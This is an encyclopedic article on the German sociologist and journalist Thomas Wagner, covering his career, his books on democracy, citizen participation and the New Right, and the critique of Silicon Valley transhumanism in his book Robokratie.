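# Thomas Wagner, the German sociologist and journalist who wrote "Robokratie"

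## Thomas Wagner's training, newspaper work and books

Thomas Wagner (born 1967) is a German cultural sociologist and journalist who works in Berlin. He has written about democracy, the intellectual far right and the history of sociology. In *Robokratie* ("Rule by robots", 2015, second edition 2016), he challenged Silicon Valley's hopes for artificial intelligence. He has a doctorate but left university work early. He taught reading and writing for some years, and became known through his newspaper work and books that often began as interviews.

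### Dresden, Münster and Berlin

Wagner worked as a cultural sociologist at the Technische Universität Dresden until 1999, according to the German National Library's biographical entry, which EconBiz reproduces on its author page *Thomas Wagner*. The entry does not give his starting date or rank, but the post was presumably a junior one because he did not yet have his doctorate.

Wagner's birthplace is uncertain. *Thomas Wagner*, an entry in the volunteer-run book database BookBrainz, gives Rheinberg in its text and Rheinsberg in its data field. When he was born in 1967, Rheinberg was in West Germany and Rheinsberg was in the communist East. Rheinberg is slightly more likely because it is in the same federal state as Münster, where Wagner took his doctorate.

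The University of Münster awarded Wagner his doctorate in 2002, three years after he left Dresden. His thesis was published as a 398-page book, *Irokesen und Demokratie* (2004) ("The Iroquois and Democracy"), subtitled "a contribution to the sociology of intercultural communication". It starts from a dispute among historians of the US constitution in the 1980s and 1990s. Some held that the founders had modelled their work on the political institutions of the Iroquois, a confederation of Native American nations. Others saw only the influence of Locke, Montesquieu and perhaps the Swiss cantons. The two sides argued at length over whether the council fire, the liberty tree or the bundle of arrows on the American seal was Indian or European in origin.

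Wagner criticized both sides, and Gerhard Hauck (2006), writing in *Rezensionen*, the review pages of the journal *Peripherie*, thought he had good reason to. Wagner argued that colonists and Iroquois had developed a "woodland diplomacy" over decades of trade, and that the goods they exchanged gave them shared symbols to which each group could attach its own ideas. He then traced the figure of "the Indian" through American politics. Jefferson's circle saw a republican model to admire, Hamilton's saw backwardness, and the suffragettes saw a matriarchal society worth copying. Wagner concluded in his thesis that the claim of Iroquois influence was weak as scholarship but had been politically useful, because it gave people under constant pressure to assimilate a way to assert themselves.

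By then he was earning at least part of his living elsewhere. The National Library entry describes him as a lecturer in creative writing and literacy who worked with children and mentally disabled adults, and it names a Berlin association, Lernmobil e.V. LUXEMBURG's undated author note, *Thomas Wagner*, uses nearly the same words, so both probably come from a text he supplied. LUXEMBURG is the journal of the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation, which is close to the party Die Linke (The Left). The note accompanies an article on a public dispute that broke out in 2009, which suggests he was still teaching literacy about ten years after Dresden.

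Wagner does not appear to have explained in print why he left the university. In an essay drawn from his second book, *Die Einmischer* (2010), he complained that teaching duties, grant applications, committees and the pressure to publish leave young scholars no time to speak up in public, and that they almost inevitably lose sight of the larger picture. He also considered most journalists too conformist, and put his hopes in novelists instead.

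### From *junge Welt* to the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*

According to the LUXEMBURG note, Wagner wrote as a freelance for *junge Welt*, the *Wochenzeitung* (WOZ) and *Graswurzelrevolution* ("grassroots revolution"). *junge Welt* is a Marxist daily in Berlin that began as the newspaper of East Germany's communist youth organisation. WOZ is a left-wing weekly in Zurich, and *Graswurzelrevolution* is a monthly for anarchists and pacifists.

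Two early articles are certainly his, because he cites them in the essay from *Die Einmischer*. In December 2007 he wrote in *junge Welt* about the novelist Martin Mosebach, a self-declared reactionary. In the spring of 2008 he described, for the antifascist magazine *Der rechte Rand* ("the right-wing fringe"), a network of right-wing intellectuals who were promoting the Colombian writer Nicolás Gómez Dávila in Germany. Both articles are about right-wing authors whom the cultural establishment had begun to praise. He was writing about the intellectual right about ten years before he published the book that made him known for the subject.

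At some point Wagner was also an editor at *junge Welt*. Perlentaucher's *Thomas Wagner*, a running file of items from a German digest of the culture pages, calls him a former editor of the paper in a passing remark from August 2017. Neither the digest nor the library entry gives his dates there or the desk he worked on. If he was still a freelancer around 2009 or 2010, as the LUXEMBURG note implies, he most likely became an editor after that and left before the summer of 2017, though he may have been on the staff earlier.

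In 2017 the range of papers widened quickly. The occasion was Wagner's *Die Angstmacher* (2017) ("The Fearmongers"), his book on the New Right and the student revolt of 1968. The weekly *Die Zeit* reviewed it in August. In October the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large liberal daily, put to him and to an expert on right-wing extremism the question of whether one should talk to the right at all, and the *Berliner Zeitung* interviewed him in December. He also began to appear as an author in papers with far more readers than *Graswurzelrevolution*:

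- **December 2017, *taz*** (a left-wing, green-leaning daily in Berlin): the left should learn from the right, which had learned from the left.
- **February 2018, *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, or NZZ** (Zurich's liberal-conservative daily): a worried piece on the influence of transhumanists, people who want to overcome the limits of human biology by technology, on the debate about the risks of AI.
- **May 2018, NZZ:** an essay on the Italian Futurists as the inventors of political provocation.
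- **January 2019, *taz*:** an argument for reining in companies, with a new legal form for firms that commits them to the common good.
- **January 2019, *Der Freitag*** (a left-wing weekly in Berlin): a conversation with the literary scholar Helmut Lethen, whose wife is active among the far-right Identitarians.
- **February 2019, *taz*:** the last piece of his in the digest.

Perlentaucher also quotes him from the conservative daily *Die Welt* in March 2018, where he complained that protests at the book fair were free advertising for right-wing publishers. Perlentaucher's summary doesn't make clear whether he wrote an article or gave an interview.

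In 2018, the year of both NZZ pieces, Wagner also published an eight-page reply to a critic in *Das Argument*, a Marxist theory journal. He cites the reply and the second NZZ essay side by side in his chapter for *Die Neue Rechte. Hintergründe und Hauptelemente neurechten Denkens* (Haas, Schmincke and colleagues, 2020), a volume that the student union of the Technische Universität Darmstadt published. Because he kept at least one outlet of the old kind, the new ones probably don't reflect a radical's drift towards the centre. They more likely reflect demand. After the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) entered the federal parliament in the September 2017 election, editors across the political spectrum wanted someone who had talked in person with the people behind its ideas.

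Descriptions of him changed over the same period. The LUXEMBURG note calls him a cultural sociologist, a freelancer and a literacy teacher. Perlentaucher's items from 2017 to 2019 no longer mention teaching. They call him a "left-wing sociologist", a "sociologist and journalist" or a "cultural sociologist", and usually name *Die Angstmacher*. EconBiz also lists him as a "political scientist", but its entry shows no degree or post in that subject. Only "cultural sociologist" appears throughout, and it was still in use in 2019, twenty years after his job in Dresden ended.

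### The meaning of "New Right"

The New Right (*Neue Rechte*) is a current of intellectuals, publishers and activists to the right of mainstream conservatism who seek political influence through culture and ideas. Its members run presses, magazines and summer schools, and stage protests designed to attract media coverage, but they mostly leave winning elections to others. In an interview with the *Berliner Zeitung*, Wagner briefly described the New Right as a circle of intellectuals with influence on the AfD.

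Armin Mohler, a Swiss-born writer who admired the anti-democratic right of the 1920s, was one of the New Right's most important early thinkers. Götz Kubitschek, a former army officer, runs the publishing house Antaios from the village of Schnellroda in eastern Germany. In 2008, he and his associates tried out symbolic disruption by disturbing a reading by the novelist Günter Grass, which got them onto the evening news. The Identitarians, a younger group of activists, later took up this tactic.

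Scholars disagree about the term. The editors of the Darmstadt volume concede in their foreword that the name for the phenomenon is still fiercely disputed. It might be a populist movement organised around a party, or the party might be only one expression of a wider cultural change, and some look for an economic cause. The political scientist Samuel Salzborn, who contributed to the same volume, places the New Right within German right-wing extremism in the title of his chapter. Wagner is more inclined to distinguish between groups within it. In *Die Welt* he said it was a mistake to lump together national conservatives, "national Bolsheviks" and fascists. The difference matters in practice because anyone who regards the whole current as extremist has less reason to debate with any part of it.

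### The books and their publishers

Wagner's early books came from an academic press and small left-wing publishers. *Die Einmischer* (roughly "The Meddlers") appeared with Argument in Hamburg, which belongs to the same Marxist milieu as the journal *Das Argument*. *Robokratie* appeared with PapyRossa, a small left-wing press in Cologne. With *Die Angstmacher* he moved to Aufbau, once the leading literary publisher of East Germany and still a well-known general house. *Abenteuer der Moderne* ("The Adventure of Modernity") came out in 2025 with Klett-Cotta in Stuttgart, whose parent firm dates its founding to 1659. A literary agency placed the book, and it went into a second printing within the year.

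| Year | Title | Publisher | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | *Irokesen und Demokratie* | LIT, Münster | The doctoral thesis, on the dispute over Iroquois influence on the US constitution |
| 2010 | *Die Einmischer* | Argument, Hamburg | Interviews with politically committed writers |
| 2015, revised 2016 | *Robokratie* | PapyRossa, Cologne | Silicon Valley and the idea that human beings are becoming obsolete |
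| 2017 | *Die Angstmacher* | Aufbau, Berlin | The New Right and its debts to 1968 |
| 2025 | *Abenteuer der Moderne* | Klett-Cotta, Stuttgart | West German sociology from 1949 to 1969, told through Theodor W. Adorno and Arnold Gehlen |

Wagner also wrote two books about democracy, *Demokratie als Mogelpackung* ("Democracy as a Sham") and *Die Mitmachfalle* ("The Participation Trap"), and another on the digital economy, *Das Netz in unsere Hand!* ("Put the Net in Our Hands!"). *Der Dichter und der Neonazi* ("The Poet and the Neo-Nazi") is about the friendship between the poet Erich Fried and the neo-Nazi Michael Kühnen. Wagner and the philosopher Jan Rehmann edited a volume on the dispute that the philosopher Peter Sloterdijk set off in 2009 by attacking the tax state. Their introduction to the dispute is published in LUXEMBURG as "Angriff der Leistungsträger?", roughly "Attack of the High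 Achievers?".

Wagner has changed publishers more than his working method, which relies on interviews. For *Die Einmischer* he interviewed novelists and songwriters between 2007 and 2009, among them Juli Zeh, Ilija Trojanow and Robert Menasse. He also interviewed Dietmar Dath, a Marxist science fiction writer, and warmly praised Dath's pamphlet on machines and socialism, *Maschinenwinter* (2008). That praise is an early sign of the interest in technology that later led to *Robokratie*. For *Die Angstmacher* he interviewed figures on the political right, including Kubitschek, in the autumn of 2016, and Martin Sellner, the head of the Identitarians in Austria.

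The people in *Abenteuer der Moderne* are dead, so Wagner works from letters and broadcasts. The book opens in East Berlin in 1965 with two communists at a tape recorder, listening to a radio debate between Adorno, the left's most famous sociologist, and the conservative Gehlen. Surprisingly, they side with Gehlen. Wagner clearly likes scenes in which people take an unexpected political side.

The German National Library files *Robokratie* under "rule" and "democracy" as well as "technical progress" and "posthumanism", which suggests that the book may fit with the others in this list better than it first appears to.

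### Other people named Thomas Wagner

Thomas Wagner is a common name in Germany, and press archives do not separate the people who share it. The 152 items under "Thomas Wagner" in the digest's file belong to at least two men, the sociologist and an art critic born in 1955 who studied German and philosophy in Heidelberg and Brighton. According to *Thomas Wagner*, a short biography in the German Design Council's magazine, the critic began writing for the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* (FAZ), Germany's leading conservative daily, in 1986 and was its editor for visual arts and design from 1991 to 2007. He surely wrote the FAZ's March 2016 obituary of the painter Rolf-Gunter Dienst, and very probably a glowing review of a Dan Flavin exhibition from January 2013.

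An article's subject is not a reliable guide to whether the sociologist or the art critic wrote it. The sociologist wrote the May 2018 NZZ essay on the Italian Futurists, as he confirms in a footnote in the Darmstadt volume, but the digest lists it in its arts column, next to an item on Paul Klee.

Library catalogues can also mislead by listing different people's work under one name. The entry for *Wagner, Thomas* in KrimDok, a criminology database, carries a warning that it may cover several people. It lists work on social exclusion and on illegal migration in the terms of Niklas Luhmann's systems theory. Nothing connects this work with the Wagner who wrote *Robokratie*, though it is easy to attribute to him by mistake because the topics suit a sociologist.

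The German National Library assigns each author a number, and Wagner's, 129550183, is a fairly safe way to identify his books. Newspaper articles have no comparable identifier. An article can be safely attributed to him only if the newspaper identifies its author as the sociologist or names one of his books, or if he cites the article himself.

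## His positions on democracy, the New Right and the state

Wagner gave an early statement of his views on democracy in a dispute about taxes. In 2009 the philosopher Peter Sloterdijk proposed that Germany abolish income tax and let the rich finance the state with voluntary gifts, so that they would be praised for their generosity instead of feeling guilty about their success. An article in The World, *Germany's welfare state under fire* (2017), treats the proposal as a deliberate provocation that caused more anger than even Sloterdijk can have expected. He followed it with a manifesto, "Aufbruch der Leistungsträger" (roughly "The High Achievers Set Out"). The political monthly Blätter took such outbursts as a sign that resentment from above was spreading into the middle of society. The title of Wagner and Jan Rehmann's 2010 volume, "Attack of the High Achievers?", plays on the manifesto's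 title.

The quarrel was about democracy as much as money. Parliament decides what the wealthy owe in tax, and voters can replace the parliament, but Sloterdijk's scheme would leave that decision to the donors.

Rehmann and Wagner answered Sloterdijk with ideology critique, which means showing whose interests an argument serves. In *Liberale Staatskritik in der Krise*, the political scientist Frank Nullmeier (2012) agreed that this was necessary but didn't think it was enough. Sloterdijk had set up a choice between coercion and free giving, and Nullmeier thought his opponents lacked a theory of democracy that could explain why taxes belong to a shared political life. He suspected that this gap was one reason the attack on the tax state had drawn such a response. His criticism also fits some of what Wagner wrote next, in which Wagner is often clearer about who profits from an arrangement than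 about what should replace it.

### Participation as a trap

In *Demokratie als Mogelpackung* (2011), Wagner warned that Germany was on a gentle road to Bonapartism. The word comes from Napoleon III, emperor of France from 1852 to 1870, who ruled through repression and plebiscites (direct popular votes) and claimed to speak for the nation, bypassing its parties. Wagner took the milder term "soft Bonapartism" from the Italian philosopher Domenico Losurdo. It describes a head of government who poses as the citizens' direct partner and presents party and union officials as unnecessary.

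A single employee has little power against a large company, and Wagner thinks only trade unions and parties can make up for that. He therefore distrusts businesspeople who call for more direct democracy. In *Strategische Dialogbereitschaft* (2012), an essay for a Marxist journal, he cites Patrick Adenauer, a former spokesman for Germany's family firms, who expected popular initiatives to give owners more influence than parliament alone does, for example against high taxes. Wagner also saw an overlap with New Right writers who want a president backed by a plebiscite to replace parliamentary government.

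His main example of soft Bonapartism is the "Dialogue on Germany's Future" that Chancellor Angela Merkel held in 2012, with 128 experts, a website for suggestions and a few public meetings. At the first meeting, in Erfurt, she gave about 90 minutes to 100 selected citizens, less than a minute each. In *Einbinden* (2012), an essay published by the civil liberties association Humanistische Union, Wagner complained that unions and left-wing groups had hardly any place in the dialogue, and that Merkel came across as a kindly person with no party or programme. He has a point about the staging, but the comparison with Napoleon III is a stretch, since Napoleon kept himself in power through a coup and Merkel faced an ordinary parliamentary election the following year.

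*Die Mitmachfalle* (2013) is about a more everyday technique, and his case is stronger here. He summarised it in *Bürgerprotest in der Mitmachfalle* (2013), an article in the left-wing social science journal *PROKLA*. The article begins with a study commissioned by the energy company RWE, which feared that protests against new power lines would drive up costs. RWE's consultants advised making citizen participation a normal part of planning because it wins acceptance.

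According to Wagner, the trap works roughly like this. The developer invites likely opponents to talks before they have had time to organise. The talks cover only how to build, not whether to. Some critics accept, which makes those who stay away look unreasonable. The participants' local knowledge improves the plan at no cost to the developer, who can later point to the talks as proof of consent. Nothing agreed in the talks is binding. Hans-Peter Meister and Christopher Gohl, two leading practitioners of this kind of mediation, wrote openly that under representative democracy it cannot and should not bind a political decision.

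One of Wagner's examples is Frankfurt airport. Conflict over a new runway had put the Social Democrat-led government of Hesse under severe pressure, and in the 1990s the state premier Hans Eichel turned to mediation over further expansion. According to Wagner, the dispute moved from the political question to technical and procedural ones, and the resistance lost legitimacy once well-known organisations had joined the talks. He relies on Michael Wilk, an anarchist who had campaigned against the airport since the 1970s. Wilk knew the conflict first-hand, but he was hardly neutral about why his own side had weakened.

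The same is true of participatory budgets on a smaller scale. Residents may vote on where their town should make cuts, but not on whether to make them.

Wagner calls this a "passive revolution", the Italian communist Antonio Gramsci's term for rulers taking over their opponents' demands in order to stay in power. Protest groups had themselves developed many of the methods since the 1960s to hold fragile alliances together. Wagner thinks consensus-seeking works well among allies but puts the weaker side at a disadvantage when it is dealing with an opponent. He blames the sociologists Ulrich Beck and Anthony Giddens for making dialogue respectable in place of class conflict. He also criticizes the party Die Linke, complaining that its spokeswoman on internet policy had replaced the old slogan about expropriating the Springer press with advice on learning to use the internet.

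Heiner Geißler, one of the people Wagner attacks, was a former general secretary of the conservative CDU who mediated in the dispute over Stuttgart 21, a project to put the city's main station underground. He argued that imposing large projects from above leads to mass protest and years of paralysis, and that early participation wins back trust. Gohl, another of Wagner's targets, considered whether organised dialogue was a cynical form of social engineering. He thought it was not, because the outcome stays open and the rules protect participants from manipulation. Wagner replied that fair rules do not make the parties equal, an objection that Gohl's safeguards do not address. A corporation has money, lawyers and friends in the media, and a government also has the police.

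Much of this concerns consultation, though, whereas voters in a binding referendum can stop an airport. The former constitutional judge Gertrude Lübbe-Wolff defended direct democracy in her 2023 book *Demophobie*. In a review, Michael Koß (2024) picks out flexible majorities as probably her most important argument, because people can form a different majority on each question instead of accepting one party's whole package. He also found two category errors in the book. The parliament of Rhineland-Palatinate gave the usual counterargument in the paper *Alle befragen, niemanden in die Pflicht nehmen* (2026), that a vote reduces a complicated matter to yes or no and leaves little room for compromise or later adjustment. Wagner objects instead that direct votes favour those who can already afford a campaign, and whether that applies depends on who has the money in a given case.

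*Mitmach-Demokratie als Falle* (Interface, 2016) records that Wagner defended his view on regional television in August 2016, saying that the usual procedures mostly bring less democracy. Ralf-Uwe Beck, of the campaign group Mehr Demokratie ("More Democracy"), wanted to send every household an information booklet before a vote. The theologian Richard Schröder blamed citizens, who he thought were grumbling more and informing themselves less. The fourth guest, Anna Wohlfarth, ran a Berlin foundation that Wagner had mocked four years earlier for sponsoring a project on "collaborative democracy". He had quoted a dictionary's definition of "collaboration" as helping an enemy occupier.

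Andrea Bues gives a fair assessment of *Die Mitmachfalle* in her review *Wagner, Thomas (2013): Die Mitmachfalle* (2014). She admired the research, which names the people behind each project and traces their connections. One of Wagner's cases was the BMW Guggenheim Lab in Berlin, which presented itself as an open forum on the city's future and which he called a marketing circus. Bues objected to his standard for participation, which is that it makes real progress only if people also gain democratic control over economic decisions and the ownership of the means of production. She thought this was too much to ask, and that the book at times attacks everyone who falls short of it.

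That seems right, because no hearing about night flights could pass such a test, so the test cannot separate a fraudulent hearing from a merely modest one. Wagner portrays even Geißler, who wanted citizens to have a real say, as a clever man trying to save private property. But as Bues also noted, many of the examples fail by a much lower standard. In 2012 the federal transport ministry stated on its website that parliament decides whether the country needs a project, and that citizens take no part in that decision.

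### 1968 and talking with the right

In *Die Angstmacher*, as in his books on participation, Wagner argues that political opponents take over each other's methods. The books on participation describe companies and conservatives borrowing from protest movements, while *Die Angstmacher* traces the New Right to the student revolt of 1968 and argues that it learned from the left how to provoke and get attention. For the book he interviewed Götz Kubitschek and Martin Sellner, two of the movement's best-known strategists, which let him ask them about this directly. He returned to Merkel in a December 2017 interview with the *Berliner Zeitung*, summarised by Perlentaucher, in which he said that she tried to bind every current in society to herself in order to keep power, and that she and Helmut Kohl before her had helped create the conditions for the AfD.

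Historians and journalists have mostly disputed Wagner's dating of the New Right's origins. Richard Gebhardt (2017), in *Adoptivkinder statt Geburtshelfer* ("Adopted Children Instead of Midwives"), published in the left-wing weekly *Jungle World*, called the thesis overstated, though he accepted that the 1968 revolt had a nationalist current of its own. Eurozine's *‘Rechte Hefte’*, an essay on right-wing magazines that Berfrois republished, puts more weight on continuity with the Nazi period and the early Federal Republic. The French chronology is also a problem for Wagner, because GRECE, the main organisation of the French New Right, held its founding meeting in Nice in January 1968, months before the student protests in Paris.

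Both sides of the debate over whether the New Right was born in 1968 can find support in the career of Wolfgang Günther, whom Müller and Zetzsche (2026) discuss in *Von Linken lernen* ("Learning from the Left"). Günther, born in 1941, belonged to a group of young "national revolutionaries" who published in 1968. One of their articles appeared next to a review of a book on Germany's New Left, so they were certainly paying attention to the left. But they were promoted by Arthur Ehrhardt, a former SS officer who edited the far-right magazine *Nation Europa*. The old right gave the young men a place to publish, and they looked to the left for ideas about how to use it. This is a weaker claim than saying the New Right was born in 1968, but it is probably more accurate.

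The louder dispute was about whether to talk to people on the New Right at all. Wagner favors talking to them, partly because he thinks protests only help right-wing publishers, and partly because he sees differences within the right that are hard to discover without conversation.

Wagner explored a much harder case in *Der Dichter und der Neonazi*. Erich Fried, a Jewish poet who had fled Vienna in 1938, was a moral authority on the West German left. He publicly defended Michael Kühnen, the country's best-known neo-Nazi, and according to the Viennese magazine NU, he then befriended him, to the horror of many admirers. NU considers the story directly relevant to how to speak with people who hold extreme views today. But it is a weak argument for such conversations, because Kühnen remained a neo-Nazi until his death in 1991.

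Wagner's past influenced the reception of *Die Angstmacher*. When Adam Soboczynski reviewed the book in *Die Zeit*, Perlentaucher announced the review by joking that Wagner's former newspaper, *junge Welt*, made even *Neues Deutschland*, once the organ of East Germany's ruling party, look like a campaign paper for neoliberalism.

The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* questioned Wagner alongside David Begrich, who studies right-wing extremism in Saxony-Anhalt, where the AfD is especially strong. Begrich approaches the matter from the opposite side. He contributed to Miteinander e.V.'s booklet *Kulturkampf von rechts* (2020), whose editors insist that the people who suffer from right-wing violence must be heard above all. After the domestic intelligence service classified the whole AfD as extremist in 2025, he called in a taz commentary for society to stop treating it as a normal party. Holding a public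 debate with Kubitschek more or less means treating him as a normal political opponent, whatever anyone says on stage.

Robert Feustel writes in *Substanz und Supplement* that refusing to talk to the right can feed its image of itself as a victim, but that offering it a podium can carry demagogy to more people. An article in Jungle World was blunter about the slogan "Talk with the right", the title of another 2017 book. The writer had heard speakers at a right-wing demonstration call the counter-demonstrators rats and threaten them with mutilation, and saw no basis for a conversation there. By contrast, a later essay in Blätter argued that people who refuse to engage with New Right ideas limit themselves, because they miss the groundwork that comes before open revolt.

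Some of this disagreement disappears if one distinguishes interviews for a book from public debates. The worry about giving the right a stage hardly applies to Wagner's book interviews, because he chose the questions and could put the answers in context. Readers also learned something about how the New Right thinks. The worry applies much more to public debates, and Wagner has offered little evidence that debating the right weakens it. He lectured on the question in Neustadt in June 2022. The university RPTU's *Review of Thomas Wagner's lecture on the limits of democratic discourse* (2022) concludes that there are no simple answers.

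Wagner warns against lumping everyone on the right together, but his own practice has not been wholly consistent with this. In 2022, he and Rehmann returned to Sloterdijk with a chapter in Klaus Weber's collection *sloterdijk*, an odd place for Wagner to publish given that warning, since it is the first volume of a series on "figures of fascisation". In his introduction, Weber asks whether Sloterdijk is preparing the way for a new fascism and makes fairly clear that he thinks so. Wagner and Rehmann are milder in their title, where they call Sloterdijk a Nietzschean "cynic of domination".

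### Life without a state, and two theorists of modern life

*Fahnenflucht in die Freiheit* ("Desertion into Freedom", 2022) returns to the subject of Wagner's doctoral thesis, the political life of people outside European states, and extends it to the whole world. He argues that a large part of humanity lived without a state until well into modern times. Many of these people, or their ancestors, had been subjects of a state, knew how it worked and had fled to places it could not easily reach, where they founded communities of free and equal members. Wagner therefore rejects the ideas that stateless peoples were survivors of an early stage of development and that the Greeks invented democracy.

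Gerhard Hauck, who had thought well of Wagner's thesis on the Iroquois, reviewed the new book for *Peripherie* in 2023. He accepted nearly all of the argument but called its execution amateurish. He listed the peoples covered in the first sixty pages, from the Fon of Dahomey and the Inuit to Neolithic Britons and the hill peoples of Southeast Asia, none of whom gets more than three paragraphs. Anthropologists have long known that customs that look alike can mean quite different things in different societies, so a series of short examples proves little. This criticism is especially painful for Wagner because his thesis was about how colonists and Iroquois gave different meanings to the same symbols.

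Hauck also found a contradiction in Wagner's argument. Wagner uses twentieth-century studies of African "tribes without rulers" to show how early humans might have lived as equals. This treats living people as relics of the distant past, the mistake he set out to attack.

Hauck was most critical of Wagner's account of democracy among Caribbean pirates. Life aboard may well have been less hierarchical than in the navy, but a crew of at most a hundred men, without women or children, is not a society, and some of these crews sailed on government commissions or traded in slaves. Hauck found the pages on ancient Israel before the kings more interesting. Wagner presents it as a league of tribes without a central power and quotes at length from the biblical fable mocking kingship. Even here, Hauck noted, he never examines who held power inside the tribes. Hauck judged the book well written, sometimes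 even funny, but of very limited use as scholarship.

It also fits poorly with Wagner's earlier work. He had defended the tax state against Sloterdijk, and the parties and unions of the old Federal Republic against Merkel, but ten years later his heroes are deserters. The two positions can be partly reconciled, since in both he cares about whether ordinary people have the means to refuse. They might do so by joining a union or by leaving for the hills, though the second option is closed to anyone who depends on a public pension.

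Wagner's *Abenteuer der Moderne* (2025) centers on Arnold Gehlen, who believed that human beings cannot live without firm institutions. Gehlen had made his career under the Nazis, and after the war he wanted sociology to help administrators keep a complicated society stable. The book also follows Theodor W. Adorno, who had returned from exile and wanted sociology to help liberate people and make them face the Nazi past. Its fifteen chapters cover details of both men's lives, including their television habits. The sociology website Soziopolis titled its review *Der Anthropologe und die Dialektiker* (2025), "The Anthropologist and the Dialecticians", the anthropologist being Gehlen.

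The best thing in it is the account, surprising to most readers, of how the East German philosopher Wolfgang Harich, the playwright Bertolt Brecht and the young Jürgen Habermas were all closer to Gehlen than to Adorno at one time or another. Wagner's explanation is plausible. Gehlen thought that human beings must act and build institutions to survive, and Marxists could use this idea because they put labour at the centre of history. Adorno and Gehlen also shared a fear that modern society was wearing away the individual.

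Peter Flick, a schoolteacher who reviews books for the website socialnet, found this account incomplete because Wagner never asks whether the two men's shared pessimism came from different values and led to different politics (Flick, 2025). He also faulted the epilogue for not separating Gehlen's insights into human culture, which are still worth reading, from his resentment of intellectuals. Gebhardt had made a similar complaint about *Die Angstmacher*. Wagner is very good at finding what left and right have in common, but less interested in their different purposes.

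## How he came to write about Silicon Valley and AI, and what he argues

Wagner's reasons for turning from citizens' forums to computers can only be inferred from the order and themes of his books. In the earlier ones, he asked who really decides when a company or a chancellor invites people to take part. In *Robokratie*, published in 2015, two years after *Die Mitmachfalle*, he asked much the same question about Google, which he named in the subtitle, *Google, das Silicon Valley und der Mensch als Auslaufmodell* ("Google, Silicon Valley and the Human Being as a Discontinued Model").

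In *Singularity is near*, a review essay in *Dansk Sociologi*, Henning Eichberg (2017) reports that Wagner opens his book with a lecture that the sociologist Anthony Giddens gave at the London School of Economics in 2013. Giddens surprised some of his listeners by suggesting that human beings might soon merge with their machines. He had reservations but no developed criticism. When someone asked afterwards what he, a former adviser to Tony Blair, would recommend to Britain's leading politicians, he answered that they had very little room to act. Wagner had already criticised Giddens for replacing class conflict with dialogue, so he probably saw the answer as another example of the same thinking.

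### The argument of *Robokratie*

Many of the people Wagner writes about are transhumanists, who hope that technology will free people from ageing and even death. In *Homo ex machina*, Kleine-Gunk and Sorgner (2023) trace the modern use of the word to a 1951 text by the biologist Julian Huxley. Kleine-Gunk, a doctor, and Sorgner, a philosopher, both count themselves as transhumanists, though Kleine-Gunk calls himself a sceptical one. They describe hopes of living for 250 or 500 years, of tiny robots that hunt cancer cells in the bloodstream, and of brains wired to computers. The boldest hope is mind uploading, copying a person's consciousness onto a storage medium so that it no longer needs a body.

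Wagner begins with politics, writing that the right and left in Silicon Valley both welcomed a technology they expected to make individuals freer and the state much weaker. On the right, he cites Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal who has supported plans for artificial islands outside any state's territory. He also cites a Google software engineer who proposed in 2014 that Eric Schmidt, the chairman of the company's board, should run the United States.

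The American media scholar Fred Turner (2016) described a similar convergence in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, but in his account the right came first. In the 1990s right-wing libertarians such as John Perry Barlow promised that people would leave their bodies behind and dive into cyberspace. Twenty-five years after the public launch of the internet, many on the left also seemed to think that technology was the answer. The two sides may agree less than Wagner suggests. An anarchist who fears the police and an investor who dislikes wealth taxes can both want a weaker state without wanting the same society.

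Wagner next traces the idea of a machine that surpasses its makers from the British mathematician I. J. Good through the roboticist Hans Moravec to the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Good imagined an "ultra-intelligent machine" in the 1960s. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that beat people at every intellectual task would also design better machines than they could. Those machines would design even better ones, and people would quickly fall behind. Writers now call such a system a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people in nearly every field.

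Moravec wrote in 1999 that people would then have to rethink their whole role in the world. Kurzweil, who later joined Google as a director of engineering, turned this into a forecast. He popularised the idea of the singularity, a predicted moment when machine intelligence passes human intelligence and people can no longer foresee the future.

Kurzweil bases his confidence on exponential growth. The best-known example is Moore's law, by which computing power doubles every 18 to 20 months. In *Das Zerstörungspotenzial von Big Data und Künstlicher Intelligenz für die Demokratie*, the Munich computer scientist Wolfgang Hesse (2020) puts the increase since 1965 at a factor of 2³⁰, which means the same space now holds about a billion times as much data. Kurzweil expects genetics, nanotechnology, robotics and AI to grow together in the same self-reinforcing way, until intelligence moves beyond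 biology.

The weakest part of this argument is the jump from denser chips to immortal minds. Eichberg objected that history does not follow smooth curves, and pointed to the pyramids and the Roman frontier as huge technical projects that later cultures abandoned. The forecasts about machines have since held up better than those about bodies. AI systems can now do much that seemed remote in 2015, but nobody has uploaded a mind.

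Wagner then treats belief in the singularity as a kind of religion whose aim, he says, is for man to become God through technology. He cites the British sociologist Richard Barbrook, who saw the faith in technical progress as religious, and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who saw a new religion built on the desire for immortality. Huxley, himself a supporter, also used the language of belief. In the passage that Kleine-Gunk and Sorgner quote, he said that "this new belief" needed a name and suggested transhumanism.

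Eichberg added a Russian precedent. Around the revolution of 1917, the writer Maxim Gorky and the education commissar Anatoly Lunacharsky belonged to a current known as the "god-builders", and avant-garde groups experimented with biology and engineering to produce a new human being. They drew inspiration from the factory and the assembly line, as Kurzweil does from the computer. Such parallels help explain why the idea attracts people, but they do not settle the technical question of whether a superintelligence is possible.

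Wagner's argument is stronger when he writes about money. Kurzweil and the engineer and entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University in 2008 on a NASA site in Silicon Valley. When Wagner wrote about it, it offered ten-week courses for $30,000, with team seminars and lectures by the two founders and Google co-founder Larry Page. Wagner reports that it was known as Silicon Valley's *Kaderschmiede*, a word for a school that trains a party's future officials. Students could hear a prophecy about the end of the human species and prepare to found a company in the same summer. According to Eichberg, the school used the study of human beings only as business advice for start-ups. He thought that without the investors' millions, the belief would have remained as marginal as Scientology.

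Two further chapters cover how people already use the technology. Under a heading that means roughly "Murdering more intelligently", Wagner describes military work on drones and robot vehicles, and the wish to give weapons systems more autonomy. Kurzweil had predicted more precise missions with fewer losses. Wagner also discusses the historian Ian Morris, who argued in a 2014 book that war has made humanity safer and richer in the long run. Elsewhere he discusses "social physics", the attempt to explain group behavior from large amounts of data. Eichberg, drawing on those pages, complains that the living person is reduced to statistics and models.

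On page 28, Wagner writes that the real danger is the self-surrender of human beings, not a seizure of power by robots. Hesse regards this sentence as the essence of the book. Wagner's examples suggest that by self-surrender he means people offering to give up decisions that are still theirs to make. Giddens told politicians that they could do little, and the Google engineer wanted to hand the government to a manager. Underlying this is the view, which Eichberg shares, that people are subjugated by other people, often with the help of machines, rather than by the machines themselves.

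### Two readers of the book

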